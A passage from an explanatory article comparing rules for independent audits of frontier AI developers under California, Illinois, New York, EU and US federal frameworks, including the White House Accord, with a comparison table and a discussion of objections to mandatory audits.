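Under California's rules, an engineer who helped design Heron's safeguards and left in March could not audit them until the following March. But an auditor could finish her report on Friday, apply for a job at the company on Monday and start the week after. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made her wait 12 months. A ban that ends with the audit does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to stay on good terms with a developer she hopes to work for.

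Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of this list. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the state can refer her case to the attorney general. Her report must list what she could not assess and any important gaps in her access. The report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

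California's other bill, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for choosing them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free of that company's control. Payment at market rates is acceptable if it does not depend on the result.

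One earlier version of SB 813 made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage, and a later draft created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. This removes a strong reason for companies to look for the most lenient verifier, but also much of their reason to hire one.

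The EU has stricter rules for audits of the largest online platforms, which its Digital Services Act requires every year. An auditing firm must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Illinois has no such limits, so an auditor there might approve a company and then seek consulting work from it, unless a court treats the prospect of that work as a financial interest.

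### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to their newest models, with the National Security Agency in a central role (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for oversight.

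Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Press accounts do not mention a definition of an independent auditor or any power for the auditor or the committee to stop a release. By contrast, OpenAI promised its safety committee a right of approval in agreements with two attorneys general.

An advantage of the Accord is speed, since its signers agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of that month, more than a year before Illinois requires any. State law could also give parts of the Accord some legal force. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls for catastrophic risk, it might violate California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages such risks.

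As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Participation would be a binding condition set by someone other than the developer. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

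| Instrument | Must the developer have a gate? | Must anyone independent check? | Test of independence | Can the check stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Outside tests, with two exceptions | Evaluators outside the company's control | The evaluators can't; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
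| California SB 53 (in force) | Must describe its review and follow it | No | None | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | No | None | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As in California | Yes, every year | No financial interest; fee not tied to result | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | No | No | No operational or management dependence; free of the company's control | No | Verifier can lose its designation |
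| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | No | No | Detailed rules on interests, own work and past jobs | No | Auditor can lose its registration |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls | Outside auditor | None reported | No such power reported | None |

### Objections to mandatory audits

Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing, which is 0.08% of the $500 million in revenue at which Illinois requires an audit. Six full-time assessors at an assumed $500,000 each would add $3 million, or 0.6%. The demand on the developer's own safety staff may be a more serious problem, because an engineer who spends a week explaining logs to an auditor loses that week for testing the next model.

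Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature" because nobody has agreed on objective standards for AI audits or on how to judge the auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register of auditors without clear standards would lead to poor audits and breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition urged legislators to pass the bill, saying that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems.

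Ellerveld's comparison is imperfect because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, and no equivalent rules define a safe model. This matters less for the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company did what it had promised. An auditor can determine that from sign-offs and server records. Bennett's objection is stronger against SB 813, whose verifiers would judge the risks themselves. California has until 2028 to write criteria for them, with working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

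Illinois also lets developers choose their auditors. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most blatant kind of pressure, and the lead auditor must sign the published report, which has to describe the methods, so outsiders can spot a superficial audit. But a company that dislikes this year's report can hire a different firm next year, because the law does not require multiyear contracts.

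The last objection is that companies will face a different set of rules in every state. So far the differences are small. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and Illinois 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The problem would be worse if New York's new office wrote rules that depart from the shared text. Trump has sided with the companies on this, and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

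A developer can comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that document requires independent audits at least substantially as strict as the state's own. A voluntary agreement like the White House Accord would probably not qualify.
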